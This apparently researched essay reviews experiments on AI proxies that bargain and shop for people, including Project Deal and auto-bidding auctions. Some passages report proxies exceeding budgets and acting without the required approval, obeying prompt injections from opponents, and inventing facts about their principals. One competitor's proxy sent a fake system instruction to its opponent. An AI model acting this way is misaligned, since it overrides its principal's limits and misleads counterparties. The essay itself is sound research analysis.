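The last column mostly reflects the properties, because they cost far more than the other products. It also understates the harm to sellers, because they have costs to cover. A Toyota Camry in the dataset has a retail price of $26,995 and an estimated cost of $21,596. If the seller's price fell by 14 percent from the level in the first row, his profit would drop from about $3,750 to less than $200.

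These look like differences in skill, and the models date from mid-2025 or earlier. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) tested newer models and found a different weakness. The proxies played a six-round version of Chatterjee and Samuelson's game in which they also sent each other messages. They bargained over cheap goods such as rice and soap, and the experimenters varied who knew the other side's reservation price.

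The table shows that buyers did not get most of the gains from trade, even though they knew the sellers' lowest prices and the sellers could only guess the most the buyers would pay.

| Model playing both sides | Seller's share when only the seller knows both limits | Buyer's share when only the buyer knows both limits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28% | 35% |
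| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 35% |

The better-informed proxy always got less than half, whereas the split was roughly even when both sides knew everything. According to Miceli-Barone and colleagues, the informed proxy tended to give in to its opponent's ambitious opening offers. Honesty didn't hold it back, since a GPT-5.2 judge rated its statements close to 1 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 1 means misleading but technically true. Training the models for higher profit got them better deals but made them less honest.

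Nearly all of these negotiations ended in a deal, which doesn't contradict the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem because the sellers' and buyers' ranges of values never overlapped. For example, the rice was worth between $1.20 and $2.10 to the seller and between $2.10 and $3.00 to the buyer, so a price of $2.10 would always have been acceptable to both.

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure when proxies bargain over several features of a deal at once. The proxies accurately worked out what the other side wanted, but often made concessions on those points without getting anything they valued in return. Opening offers largely determined the result. When the experimenters required each proxy to state what it wanted in exchange for a concession, individual moves looked more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient.

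### Choosing among many sellers

A shopper's proxy also has to find a seller. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which customers' proxies search for restaurants or contractors, ask them questions, receive proposals and pay. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating.

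A purchase that met all the requirements was worth twice the average price of the items, and any other purchase was worth nothing. If a meal costs $11 on average, a customer who gets everything she asked for at that price gains $11. If she asked for outdoor seating and the restaurant has none, she loses the $11 she paid. Choosing the wrong business therefore hurts her much more than overpaying by a dollar.

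When the search tool returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. Every model did worse with a more realistic keyword search, but the better models still beat a shopper who picks the cheapest business that sells the right items without checking the extras.

When the number of search results rose from three to a hundred, the customers' total gain fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning in this test, so its result may be a poor guide to how it performs with more reasoning. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they found.

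The proxies also tended to accept the first proposal they received. Depending on the model and the market, they chose it 60 to 100 percent of the time, and they almost never chose the third. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study, chose the first every time in some settings. These percentages don't measure how much customers lost, because a customer loses nothing by taking the first of several equally good offers. But if most proxies behave this way, a business gains more by answering quickly than by lowering its price.

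Bansal and colleagues attribute the customers' losses to mistakes by the proxies, not to a conflict of interest between proxy and customer. That fits the design, since every proxy had instructions to maximise its customer's gain and no provider earned a fee for steering her elsewhere. The experiment provides little evidence about haggling or keeping a secret, because it didn't measure what customers' proxies gave away.

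### Revealing what the principal would pay

In Zhu and colleagues' negotiations, some buyers paid more than the retail price, mainly when the budget was 20 percent above it. In the conversations the experimenters examined, the seller often asked about the budget early, the buyer's proxy answered, and the seller then raised its price towards that figure. The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 avoided overpaying, but the other four models did not.

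It is less clear whether these proxies broke an instruction. The prompt in the body of the paper tells the buyer not to reveal its budget unless necessary, but the full prompt in the appendix omits this instruction. The buyer prompt in *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a later negotiation test, expressly forbids the proxy to reveal its reservation price, so revealing it in that test would clearly break an instruction.

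Proxies also got smaller discounts when they had more to spend, with a gap of nearly 9 percentage points between the largest and smallest average discounts. Budgets below the retail price explain part of this gap, since a buyer can stay within such a budget only by getting a discount. But Zhu and colleagues also found that proxies with large budgets tended to accept the first price they could afford, though a budget above the retail price shouldn't make a loyal proxy bargain less hard.

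The harm from disclosing a limit depends on how the other side uses it. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) measured this in disputes and sales, such as refunds, hospital bills and used goods, with an opponent scripted to offer exactly the principal's limit and not move once the proxy revealed it. A simple rule-based proxy that never revealed the limit got 70 percent of the best gain available. When the same proxy stated the limit in one added sentence, with its strategy unchanged, the gain fell to zero.

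Liu then tested 17 open-weight models from 2025 and 2026, including versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5. They revealed the limit in 2 to 80 percent of negotiations, depending on the model. So the problem hasn't disappeared with newer models, although Liu switched off their extended reasoning or set it low, and didn't test the largest commercial models. Liu deliberately made the opponent harsher than real ones. In Miceli-Barone and colleagues' experiment, for instance, the proxies that knew the other side's limit still got less than half of the gains.

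A proxy can also reveal how much its principal would pay without mentioning a number. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) simulated a store where a proxy shopped for headphones. In one condition, the proxy received a description of its principal, such as a graduate student on a tight budget or an audiophile with expensive equipment. The experimenters had assigned each description a limit between $50 and $500, which the proxy never saw. In the other, the proxy received the limit as a number and an instruction to keep it strictly confidential. Another program then read the conversation and estimated the most the principal would pay.

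The table shows how much the estimate rose on average when the assigned limit rose by $100. The figure would be $100 for a perfect reader and zero for one that learned nothing.

| Condition | Rise in estimate per $100 | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the shopper | $100 | $48 |
| Same conversations, with personal details removed afterwards | $93 | $50 |
| Description without any words about money | $85 | $58 |
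| Secret budget | $21 | $92 |

The proxies were fairly good at keeping a number secret, but those given a description of their principals showed the reader roughly what the principals could pay. Alavi and Nozari call the cause "role coherence", meaning the model behaves like the person it represents. The student's proxy expressed concern about a $40 price difference, and the audiophile's asked about lossless sound. Removing personal details afterwards made little difference because remarks like these remained.

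Alavi and Nozari conclude from this that instructions in the prompt can't stop the leak, and that shoppers would need something like an intermediary that turns their description into a generic request. The experiment doesn't establish that, because the two conditions differed both in what the proxy knew and in whether it had been asked to keep a secret, and no proxy received both a description and an instruction to hide it. Some leaks looked easy to prevent. In one conversation, the proxy opened by mentioning that its principal was a graduate student who wanted something that "won't drain my wallet".

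There are also reasons to be cautious about the accuracy of the estimates. Claude Haiku 4.5 played the buyer, the seller and the reader, so the reader may have been unusually good at interpreting the buyer. The experimenters chose the limits instead of getting them from real shoppers, and three descriptions meant to suggest a limit of $300 led to average estimates of $290, $386 and $480. The reader also relied on prices quoted in the conversation. Without them, it still ranked the shoppers correctly but put the audiophile's limit at $1,390 instead of $500. The seller had a fixed price list and never saw the estimates, so no shopper in the experiment paid more because of them.

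### Breaking limits and obeying the wrong person

A budget breach is easier to classify because the proxy has orders not to exceed a specific amount. Zhu and colleagues set some budgets below the seller's cost to see whether the proxies would walk away. The table shows how often a model broke its own side's limit, as a share of all its negotiations in that role.

| Model | Bought above budget | Sold below cost |
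|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| o3 | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| o4-mini | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.8% | 2.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8% | 7.9% |

Proxies went over budget only when the budget was below the retail price. The strongest bargainer, o3, did so several times as often as GPT-4o-mini, so skill at bargaining didn't guarantee that a proxy would stay within budget. Some weaker models, especially Qwen2.5-7B, kept asking for a lower price until the rounds ran out instead of walking away.

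Liu's test adds limits that depend on permission. A proxy may accept a good offer on its own but has to ask its principal about a mediocre one, and in 30 percent of the situations the principal tightens the limit partway through. Depending on the model, proxies accepted an offer or shared a protected document without the required approval in 2 to 23 percent of negotiations. Counting disclosures as well, 48 percent of the agreements they reached broke at least one duty to the principal. Liu tried fixes on one model, and neither a better prompt nor a check built into the surrounding software helped much.

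The proxy may also obey the other side. In a prompt injection, someone hides an instruction to the model in a message or listing. The opponent in Liu's experiment used such messages to ask for identity details or tell the proxy to accept an offer, and the models complied in 5 to 57 percent of the negotiations that contained one.

Bansal and colleagues let businesses' descriptions include prompt injections, fake awards, invented reviews and scare stories about competitors. With GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, the injections often redirected all payments to the cheating business. GPT-4.1 mostly resisted them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was vulnerable to some of the strongest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by the tricks, although it was among the models most likely to accept the first proposal.

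## Experiments with human principals

In the bargaining experiments, the experimenters invented the principals and gave each one a reservation price. A real person may not know what a used bicycle is worth to her, but she can say afterwards whether she is happy with what her proxy did. She may still not notice that it performed poorly, because she sees only the deals it made, not the ones it could have made.

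### A market among colleagues

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which proxies traded real belongings. In December 2025, each of 69 volunteers from the company's San Francisco office talked to Claude, Anthropic's language model, for less than ten minutes. Claude asked what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their proxy to behave. The answers went into the prompt for that person's proxy. Everyone had a $100 budget. Afterwards, Anthropic gave each person a gift card for that amount, plus what their proxy had earned and minus what it had spent.

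The proxies negotiated on Slack, the office's messaging system. A program called on them in random order, and each could post an item, make an offer or close a deal in ordinary language. They did not consult their principals after the market opened. Anthropic says it doesn't think proxies should work this way outside an experiment.

Four copies of the market ran in parallel. In two of them, every proxy ran on Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. The participants didn't know how the runs differed or which one was real. After the survey, Anthropic revealed that the real run was one of the all-Opus runs, and people brought in their things and exchanged them. In that run, the proxies had made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listings.

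### What the better model was worth

Anthropic assigned the models at random, so differences in what people had to sell can't explain the results. It compared the number of deals each person made in the two mixed runs, and the prices of the same item in different sales. The p-value in the table is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the model had no effect.

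| Measure | Difference with Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Price when selling, all four runs | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price when buying, all four runs | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, scale of 1 to 7 | +0.22 | 0.378 |

The median price was $12. The average was about $20, so each price effect was roughly an eighth of that. With 186 deals among 69 people, the average participant made about 2.7 sales and 2.7 purchases. Someone who made that many with Haiku would have lost about $14 in total.

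Two more deals per person is a large difference when the average is 5.4, but it may not mean more trade overall. The four runs produced 782 deals in total, and the real run, in which everyone had Opus, produced slightly fewer than the average of about 199 for the other three. Some of the deals that Opus users gained in the mixed runs may be deals that Haiku users lost.

A few items had a large effect on average prices. An Opus proxy asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and several buyers bid it up to $65. A Haiku proxy asked $40 for the same ruby and came down to $35. Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it for $38. In a separate comparison of 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, Opus got an average of $3.64 more per item. If the ruby and the bicycle were both among the 44, they account for more than a third of that difference.

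Prices also exist only for completed trades, which weren't selected at random. As Anthropic notes, Opus may have found better opportunities, in which case the estimates overstate what it gained by haggling. The price comparison also misses losses from items that didn't sell. If a Haiku proxy never replies to a colleague who would have paid $45 for a lamp, its principal is stuck with a lamp she wanted to get rid of, but the comparison leaves her out. The number of deals reflects some of this loss, but not the value of the missed deals.

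Stronger models also got better prices in the simulated car and property sales, but the size of the gap in this experiment is harder to apply to other markets. The participants volunteered to let their employer's product trade for them, they were dealing with colleagues, and most of the sums were small. Anthropic made both models, ran the market and analysed the results. Nobody had much reason to build a proxy that would cheat the others, and Anthropic says it didn't try to make the market especially competitive.

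### Whether the principal's instructions matter

Some participants wanted a friendly proxy because they would have to face the buyers at work. Another participant told his proxy to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Claude read all the interviews and marked the people who had asked for aggressive bargaining, and Anthropic compared their results with everyone else's.

Items from aggressive sellers sold for about $6 more, but those sellers had named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic adjusted for asking price, the difference shrank to about $1. Aggressive sellers' items were 5.2 percentage points more likely to sell, and aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than other buyers. None of these last three differences is statistically significant.

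The figures don't quite support Anthropic's conclusion that the model mattered much more than the instructions. For buyers, the p-value of 0.778 implies a margin of error of almost $4 in either direction, so aggressive instructions could have saved them $3 per item, more than Opus did. People also chose their own instructions, and those who asked for hard bargaining may have been trying to buy different things from the others.

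Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), in *Agentic Interactions*, found that instructions matter a great deal. Participants wrote two prompts for proxies that bargained over a used Toyota Camry, one for the buyer's role and one for the seller's. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so the proxies had $4,000 to divide if they agreed and nothing if they didn't. Participants could test their prompts as often as they liked before submitting them, and their bonus depended on how much their proxies won. Other participants bargained over the same car in person.

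All the principals had the same goal and the same facts. In the notation of the first section, they had the same type v and differed only in the statement s. Bronevetsky (2026), who organised a talk by Imas and published notes on it, reports that 73 percent of the variation in outcomes was associated with who wrote the prompts. The writer's identity would not have mattered if the proxies had bargained equally well from every reasonable statement of the goal. According to Imas's slides, measured characteristics of the writers explain about 17 percent of the variation, and a numerical summary of the prompts' wording explains 63 percent. These shares overlap, since a person's characteristics also affect what she writes.

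Outcomes varied at least as much when proxies bargained as when people bargained for themselves. People most often split the gains evenly. *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*, a summary by eLLMo, a company that sells simulated shoppers, reports that about 35 percent of outcomes between people were even splits, compared with 14 percent between proxies. It reports 299 people in the proxy experiment and 304 in the human one. The gender gap in results also reversed when proxies bargained, although they had no information about their principals' gender.

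Imas and colleagues call the ability to get a model to pursue one's goal "machine fluency". A principal who lacks it can be honest and still get a poor result. The revelation principle does not cover this problem, because in its proof a principal only has to report her type.

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports an even larger experiment that supports the same conclusion. For a competition, 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for proxies, which then held 180,098 negotiations over furniture, rental contracts and jobs. GPT-4.5 scored every prompt for warmth and dominance. Proxies with warm prompts reached agreement more often but earned fewer points in the agreements they reached. Proxies with dominant prompts got better terms when they agreed but ended in deadlock more often.

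The warm proxies earned more over all negotiations but less when only completed deals were counted. Studies that judge proxies by the prices they obtained can mislead in the same way, because they leave out negotiations that failed. This applies to Project Deal's price comparisons too, although Opus users there got both better prices and more deals.

The competition also shows how much a prompt can change a proxy's behavior. One entrant's proxy, "Inject+Voss", sent its opponent a fake system instruction to list its offers from the opening one to the final one, and promised that the answer would stay hidden. It claimed more value for itself than any other proxy. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) contrasts two others. "The Art of the Deal" was instructed to win by ruthless tactics, and so many opponents walked away that it claimed little value. "Therapist 2.0"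 was instructed to build rapport and then use whatever it learned to claim as much value as possible, and it did well on every measure.

Vaccaro and colleagues didn't assign the prompts at random, so people who wrote warm prompts may also have written prompts that were better in other ways. Each proxy negotiated so many times that chance is unlikely to explain the differences between proxies, but the number of people behind the proxies is much smaller than the 180,098 negotiations.

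### Why the results disagree

Anthropic notes the tension between its findings and those of Imas and colleagues. Part of the tension arises because Anthropic tested only one feature of the instructions, aggression, whereas Imas and colleagues counted every difference between one author's prompt and another's. In the negotiation competition, dominance brought better terms but fewer agreements. If the same happened in the office market, the two effects could partly cancel out in a seller's total result, even if her instructions changed how every conversation went.

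Participants in the Camry experiment wrote their own strategy and practised with it, whereas in Project Deal, Claude asked participants questions and Anthropic built the prompts from their answers. The Project Deal process may have evened out differences in machine fluency, since Claude would have asked a participant for her lowest price even if she hadn't thought to mention it.

The markets also differ. With one car, one buyer and one seller, the whole $4,000 depends on the bargaining. A colleague selling a lamp at the office can turn to another buyer if the first offers too little, so a clever opening line matters less.

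This does not explain why Imas's slides report "not much of a difference" from better models, when Project Deal found a clear one. The models in the Camry experiment may have been closer in capability than Opus and Haiku, which were the strongest and smallest in Anthropic's range. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) treats the principal, the prompt and the provider as separate sources of variation. By that scheme, Project Deal randomised only the model. Comparing the effects of prompts and models properly would require randomising both in the same market.

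### What the participants noticed

Of the 69 participants, 61 started the survey and 52 finished it. They rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05, and those made by Haiku averaged 4.06.

On such a scale, a deal rated 2 and a deal rated 6 also average 4. The averages therefore show that the ratings didn't lean towards one side, but not that people thought each deal was fair. Fairness is also a strange standard for a proxy, whose job is to do well for its principal. Two strangers might both call $35 a fair price for a lab-grown ruby even if its owner could have sold it for $65.

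The survey also asked people to rank the four runs by what they had bought and sold in each. Twenty-eight of them had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other. Seventeen ranked the Opus run higher and 11 the Haiku run, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.345).

Anthropic infers that the people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. But with only 28 people, the test could easily have missed a real preference for Opus. At least 20 of them would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant. If 65 percent of all such users preferred what Opus got them, a test of this size would find a significant preference less than a third of the time.

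The 11 may also have been right. People ranked whole sets of purchases and sales, and someone might sensibly prefer the run in which Haiku found her a book she wanted over the run in which Opus saved her $5 on things she cared less about. Anthropic knew the sellers' lowest acceptable prices from the interviews, but buyers couldn't have said what they would pay for items not yet listed. Without those values, nobody can tell whether a participant overlooked a loss or had a different idea of a good result.

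Other failures were obvious to the people concerned. One participant came to collect his purchases and found that his proxy had bought him the same snowboard he already owned. Anthropic found it uncanny that Claude had judged his taste so accurately from a short interview. But the proxy had missed that he already owned the board, which made the purchase pointless. If the board was cheap, the deal would still have looked like a success in a comparison of prices.

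Another participant had told her proxy to buy itself something for under $5. It spent $3 on 19 ping-pong balls as a present for Claude, which was an odd purchase but followed her instructions.

Some proxies also made things up about their principals' lives. In a long exchange to arrange a day out with a colleague's dog, one proxy said it had replied slowly because it was busy "moving into my new place". Anthropic suspects that Claude was imitating a person chatting online. The invention did no harm, and the outing took place. But in a sale, a proxy that invents an item's history could leave its principal to answer for a false claim she may never have read.

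### Adviser, coach or delegate

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) let people decide how much control to give up, whereas the volunteers in Project Deal gave up all control once the market opened. The researchers recruited 324 people online to trade coloured chips in groups of three, and each player had a private value for each colour. The results cover the 81 groups (243 people) in which everyone finished. On her turn, a player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two each accepted or declined in private. If both accepted, a random draw decided which of them made the trade. The game ended after nine turns, and players' bonuses depended on how much value they had gained.

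Everyone played three games in random order, each with a different kind of help from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash:

- The adviser suggested a move and gave its reasons. The player could use the suggestion, change it or ignore it.
- The coach commented on a move that the player had already drafted.
- The delegate chose a move and made it. The player could read its reasons but couldn't stop it.

Only the delegate is a full proxy. Players could choose not to use the AI on any turn, and the other players couldn't see whether they had used it.

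The table shows which kind of help people said they would choose for another game, and how much each kind raised a group's total gain. Gains are scaled so that 1 is the largest possible, and groups in an earlier experiment without AI reached 0.537.

| Kind of help | Would choose it again | Change in group's gain | p-value | p-value corrected for three comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 44% | +0.006 | 0.888 | 1.00 |
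| Coach | 15% | +0.026 | 0.506 | 1.00 |
| Delegate | 19% | +0.084 | 0.033 | 0.10 |

The remaining 21 percent wanted no help. More than twice as many people preferred the adviser as preferred the delegate, although only the delegate seems to have made groups better off. People who chose the adviser often mentioned control. One wrote, "I also like that I still have full control."

The evidence for the preference is much stronger than the evidence for the gain. The delegate's effect is no longer significant after correcting for the three comparisons, which make it more likely that one will look significant by luck. Zhu, Thain and colleagues also report that access to the delegate raised an individual's gain by 0.028, or by 0.043 after adjusting for people who never used it to make an offer, and they point out that both estimates agree with the group estimate of 0.084. This agreement adds little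 evidence, because individual and group gains are on the same scale and each estimate follows from the one before. Dividing 0.084 among three players gives 0.028, and dividing 0.028 by the 64.6 percent who used the delegate gives 0.043.

The comparison with no AI also relies on groups from the earlier experiment. Zhu, Thain and colleagues checked that the recruitment, pay and interface were the same, but they randomised only the order of the three kinds of help. The groups with a delegate also did suspiciously well. They reached about 0.62, higher than the 0.595 that all-AI groups reached in simulation, even though the human players let the delegate make only about half of their offers.

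Zhu, Thain and colleagues attribute the result to a "human filter". With the adviser, players changed 29 percent of the offers they requested from it, more often making the trade smaller than larger. With the coach, only about 30 percent revised their offer after the coach commented. When deciding whether to accept an offer, players stuck to their first decision 96 percent of the time, even if the coach recommended the opposite.

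The filter accounts for less of the gap than this suggests. AI-assisted trades gained the two traders a combined 3.20 in adviser games and 3.29 in delegate games, with about 160 such trades in each. Trades that people proposed by themselves differed more, gaining 2.68 in adviser games and 3.11 in delegate games. Good offers from the delegates may have improved everyone else's. Or, as the paper also suggests, the better bargainers may have preferred to trade without the AI when the only alternative was to give up control completely.

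In delegate games, players who never used the delegate to make an offer gained 0.218 on average, and those who did gained 0.201. Players chose for themselves whether to delegate, so the difference doesn't prove that delegating hurt them, but it gives little reason to think that keeping control was a mistake. The time limit may also have made the other two kinds of help less useful. Players had 60 seconds to make an offer, and the model took more than ten seconds to answer, which left less time to read its advice and act on it.

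Players had another sensible reason for caution, because the instructions deliberately left out how well the AI played and each player used the delegate in only one game. Players could see what they had gained in that game, but they had used the adviser and the coach in other games with different trades, so they couldn't tell how the delegate would have done in those games.

### What a satisfaction survey can detect

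A principal judges her proxy against what she expected, but a faithful proxy has to get her the best result it could have obtained. A seller who hopes to get $30 for a ruby will be pleased with $35, and she can't tell from the deal that some buyers would have paid $65.

In Project Deal, 46 percent of the people asked said they would pay for such a service, which is good evidence that the proxies saved them trouble and sold things they wanted to get rid of. A survey can also uncover purchases nobody wanted, a tone that embarrassed the principal, or a broken instruction she can check. For the snowboard, the owner's judgment was a better guide than any price comparison.

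Most bargaining losses leave no such trace. The participant who wanted a bicycle had asked his proxy to talk like a cowboy down on his luck. It did, but it also announced his whole budget of $100 in its first post. It then talked the seller of the folding bicycle down from $75 to $65. He might well be delighted with the performance and the price. The seller might have taken $50 from a buyer who hadn't named a figure, but nobody can tell from the deal or from the buyer's opinion of it.

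Project Deal's participants had more information than ordinary users will have, because the survey showed them the results of all four runs. Someone whose proxy makes a single deal sees only that deal, so her reported satisfaction is even weaker evidence of what another proxy could have got her. A provider that relied on fairness ratings would have scored Opus at 4.05 and Haiku at 4.06 and had no reason to prefer either.

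The parallel markets revealed the difference because the same instructions went to two models and the results could be compared. An ordinary seller can't repeat this, because she would need the same buyers to forget the first sale and bargain again with a different proxy. An operator could do it in simulation if it had access to everyone's proxies and instructions, but it would then also know every participant's limits. A simpler check is for a proxy to keep a record of the offers it turned down. That record would show the seller of the lamp that somebody had offered $45, but it wouldn't include a buyer her proxy never found.

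## Automated bidding in online advertising

Advertisers used software to bid for them long before shoppers could use chatbots to negotiate. When someone searches the web for running shoes, the search engine auctions the advertising space beside the results. A campaign may enter tens of thousands of such auctions in a few days, too many for a person to handle. So the advertiser sets a goal and a limit, and an auto-bidder chooses the bid for each query (a search or page view with advertising space for sale). The limit may be a budget, a target cost per sale, or a target return, the revenue each dollar of advertising must bring in. By 2020, Google, Microsoft and Facebook all offered this service.

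Li and Tang (2022), in *Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, point out that one company may supply the auto-bidders, predict how likely each query is to lead to a sale, and write the auction rules. The provider of the bidding software is then also the operator of the auction, as at eBay, and its software bids for rival advertisers.

### From a target cost to a bid

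Most of the theory assumes that advertisers are value maximisers. A value maximiser wants as many sales as possible within its limit and gains nothing from money left over. If v is the expected number of sales from a query and p is its price, the auto-bidder maximises the sum of v over the queries it wins, subject to one of these limits:

- with a budget B, the sum of p may not exceed B,
- with a target cost T, the sum of p may not exceed T times the sum of v.

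Suppose a shoe shop sets a target cost of $20 per sale, and the platform runs a second-price auction for each of four queries.

| Query | Chance of a sale | Highest rival bid | Price per expected sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | $1.00 | $10 |
| B | 5% | $0.90 | $18 |
| C | 4% | $1.20 | $30 |
| D | 2% | $1.50 | $75 |

If the auto-bidder bids $20 times the chance of a sale, it wins A and B. It pays $1.90 for 0.15 expected sales, or $12.67 per sale, well under the target. If it bids $40 times the chance of a sale, it also wins C, and the average cost rises to $16.32. Adding D would push the average to $21.90, so it stops at C. A profit maximiser earning $20 per sale would not pay $1.20 for C, which is worth only $0.80 to it. A value maximiser buys C because the cheaper sales from A and B keep its average cost under the target.

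In this method, called uniform bidding, the auto-bidder multiplies every query's value by the same number, here 40. Rivals' bids set the prices in a second-price auction, so the best plan is to buy the cheapest sales first and stop at the limit, which a single multiplier does. Gagan Aggarwal, Ashwinkumar Badanidiyuru and Aranyak Mehta proved in 2019 that uniform bidding is optimal or nearly so in strategyproof auctions. *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (2026) describes it as common in practice. *Auto-Bidding with Disentangled Advertiser Profiles and Train-Free Adaptation* (2026) describes systems that handle several limits at once and keep adjusting a few such parameters as queries arrive.

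In a first-price auction, an auto-bidder can do better than uniform bidding. The shop would pay $40 per sale with a multiplier of 40, and with a multiplier of 20 it would win A and B and pay exactly $20 per sale. An auto-bidder that could choose each bid freely would bid one cent more than the rival on each of A, B and C, winning all three for $3.13.

### Honesty by spending the whole target

An auto-bidder that never bids more than the stated target gives the advertiser a reason to overstate that target. *Incentive Mechanism Design for ROI-constrained Auto-bidding* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two auctions in which every win leads to a sale and each bid equals the advertiser's reported target. The advertiser's true target is 4, and the highest rival bid is 5 in one auction and 1 in the other. If the advertiser reports 4, it wins only the second auction. If it reports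 more than 5, it wins both at an average cost of 3, which is still within its true target.

Li and colleagues, several of whom worked at the Chinese search company Baidu, proved that an advertiser does best to state its true target cost per sale when two conditions hold. The average cost that the platform delivers must equal the stated target, and the advertiser's utility must never fall as the stated target rises. Under the first condition, an advertiser that states a target of $20 pays an average of $20 per sale, even if the platform could have found the sales for $15.

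Raising the target lowers profit per sale, which matters to an advertiser that wants profit but not to a value maximiser. As the target approaches what a sale is worth to the advertiser, profit per sale falls to zero, so the number of sales would have to grow without limit to keep total profit from falling. No workable mechanism of this kind exists unless the platform knows what a sale is worth to the advertiser, in which case it can choose the number of sales to fit. To hit the promised figures, the proposed system adjusts the auto-bidder's bids and also controls which rivals it faces and which advertising spaces it can bid on. Li and colleagues acknowledge that controlling rivals and spaces can harm other advertisers. Only a provider that also runs the auction could do this.

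### Auto-bidding incentive compatibility

The 2020 analysis takes the rivals' bids as given, while *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* (Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth, 2024) lets the rivals' auto-bidders respond. Advertisers first report their limits, and the auto-bidders then reach an equilibrium in which none can win more value without breaking its limit. An auction is auto-bidding incentive compatible if, in every such equilibrium, an advertiser does at least as well by reporting its true limit as by reporting any other.

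The results are the same for budgets and for target costs.

| Auction for each query | Auto-bidding incentive compatible? |
|---|---|
| Second-price | No |
| Other strategyproof auctions (see conditions below) | No |
| First-price, with each bid chosen freely | No |
| First-price, with uniform bidding | Yes |

The second row covers auctions that always sell, treat bidders alike and depend only on the ratio between bids. To keep bidders honest, such an auction would have to make the chance of winning follow the logarithm of that ratio. But the logarithm is negative for low bids, and a probability can't be negative.

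In first-price auctions with uniform bidding, an advertiser never wins more by understating its limit, because each winner pays its own bid. If one advertiser raises its limit, the old multipliers still keep every advertiser within its limit. The equilibrium has the highest multipliers that do so, so no multiplier or price falls. The other advertisers can't win more at these prices, so any query that has a new winner goes to the advertiser that raised its limit. But Alimohammadi and colleagues warn that an advertiser might instead split its campaign into several with different limits, because uniform bidding isn't the best way to bid in a first-price auction.

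### How a florist gains by understating its budget

The second-price case has a small counterexample. Suppose a florist with a budget of 20 and a garden centre with a budget of 49 use auto-bidders to compete for four queries, and neither auto-bidder bids more than a query's value.

| Value of query | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the florist | 2.1 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| To the garden centre | 1 | 20 | 25 | 100 |

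If the florist is honest, the auto-bidders can settle on multipliers of 0.7 for the florist and 0.91 for the garden centre. The florist wins queries 1 and 2 and pays 19.11. It can't afford query 3, which would cost another 22.75. The garden centre wins queries 3 and 4 and pays 35. It can't afford query 2, which would cost another 28.

Now suppose the florist reports a budget of 10.

1. To keep queries 1 and 2 for at most 10, the florist needs the garden centre's multiplier to be no higher than 10/21, or about 0.48.
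2. With such low bids, the garden centre wins query 3 only if the florist's multiplier is below 0.4.
3. But then queries 2, 3 and 4 together cost the garden centre less than 36. It can afford all three, so its auto-bidder raises its bids to take query 2, and the old division is no longer stable.
4. The only stable division gives the florist query 3 as well. Its auto-bidder bids full value, so queries 3 and 4 together would cost the garden centre 50, just over its budget. The garden centre settles for query 4.

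| | Florist reports 20 | Florist reports 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Florist's multiplier | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Garden centre's multiplier | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| Queries the florist wins | 1 and 2 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Value to the florist | 42.1 | 72.1 |
| Florist pays | 19.11 | 10 |

So the florist gets more value for about half the money. But an honest report could also have led to the better division, for instance with multipliers of 1 for the florist and 0.3 for the garden centre, so the lie helps only by ruling out the worse division.

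The example also depends on the definition of equilibrium. In the honest case, the garden centre bids less than full value while leaving 14 of its budget unspent. *Complexity of Autobidding Equilibria in GSP Sponsored Shopping* (2026) uses a stricter definition under which an auto-bidder with money left must bid full value, which would exclude the honest outcome in the table. The general theorem doesn't depend on unspent money, since both budgets run out in its proof, which uses infinitely many tiny queries. Even in that setting, there is always another equilibrium in which a bigger budget brings more value.

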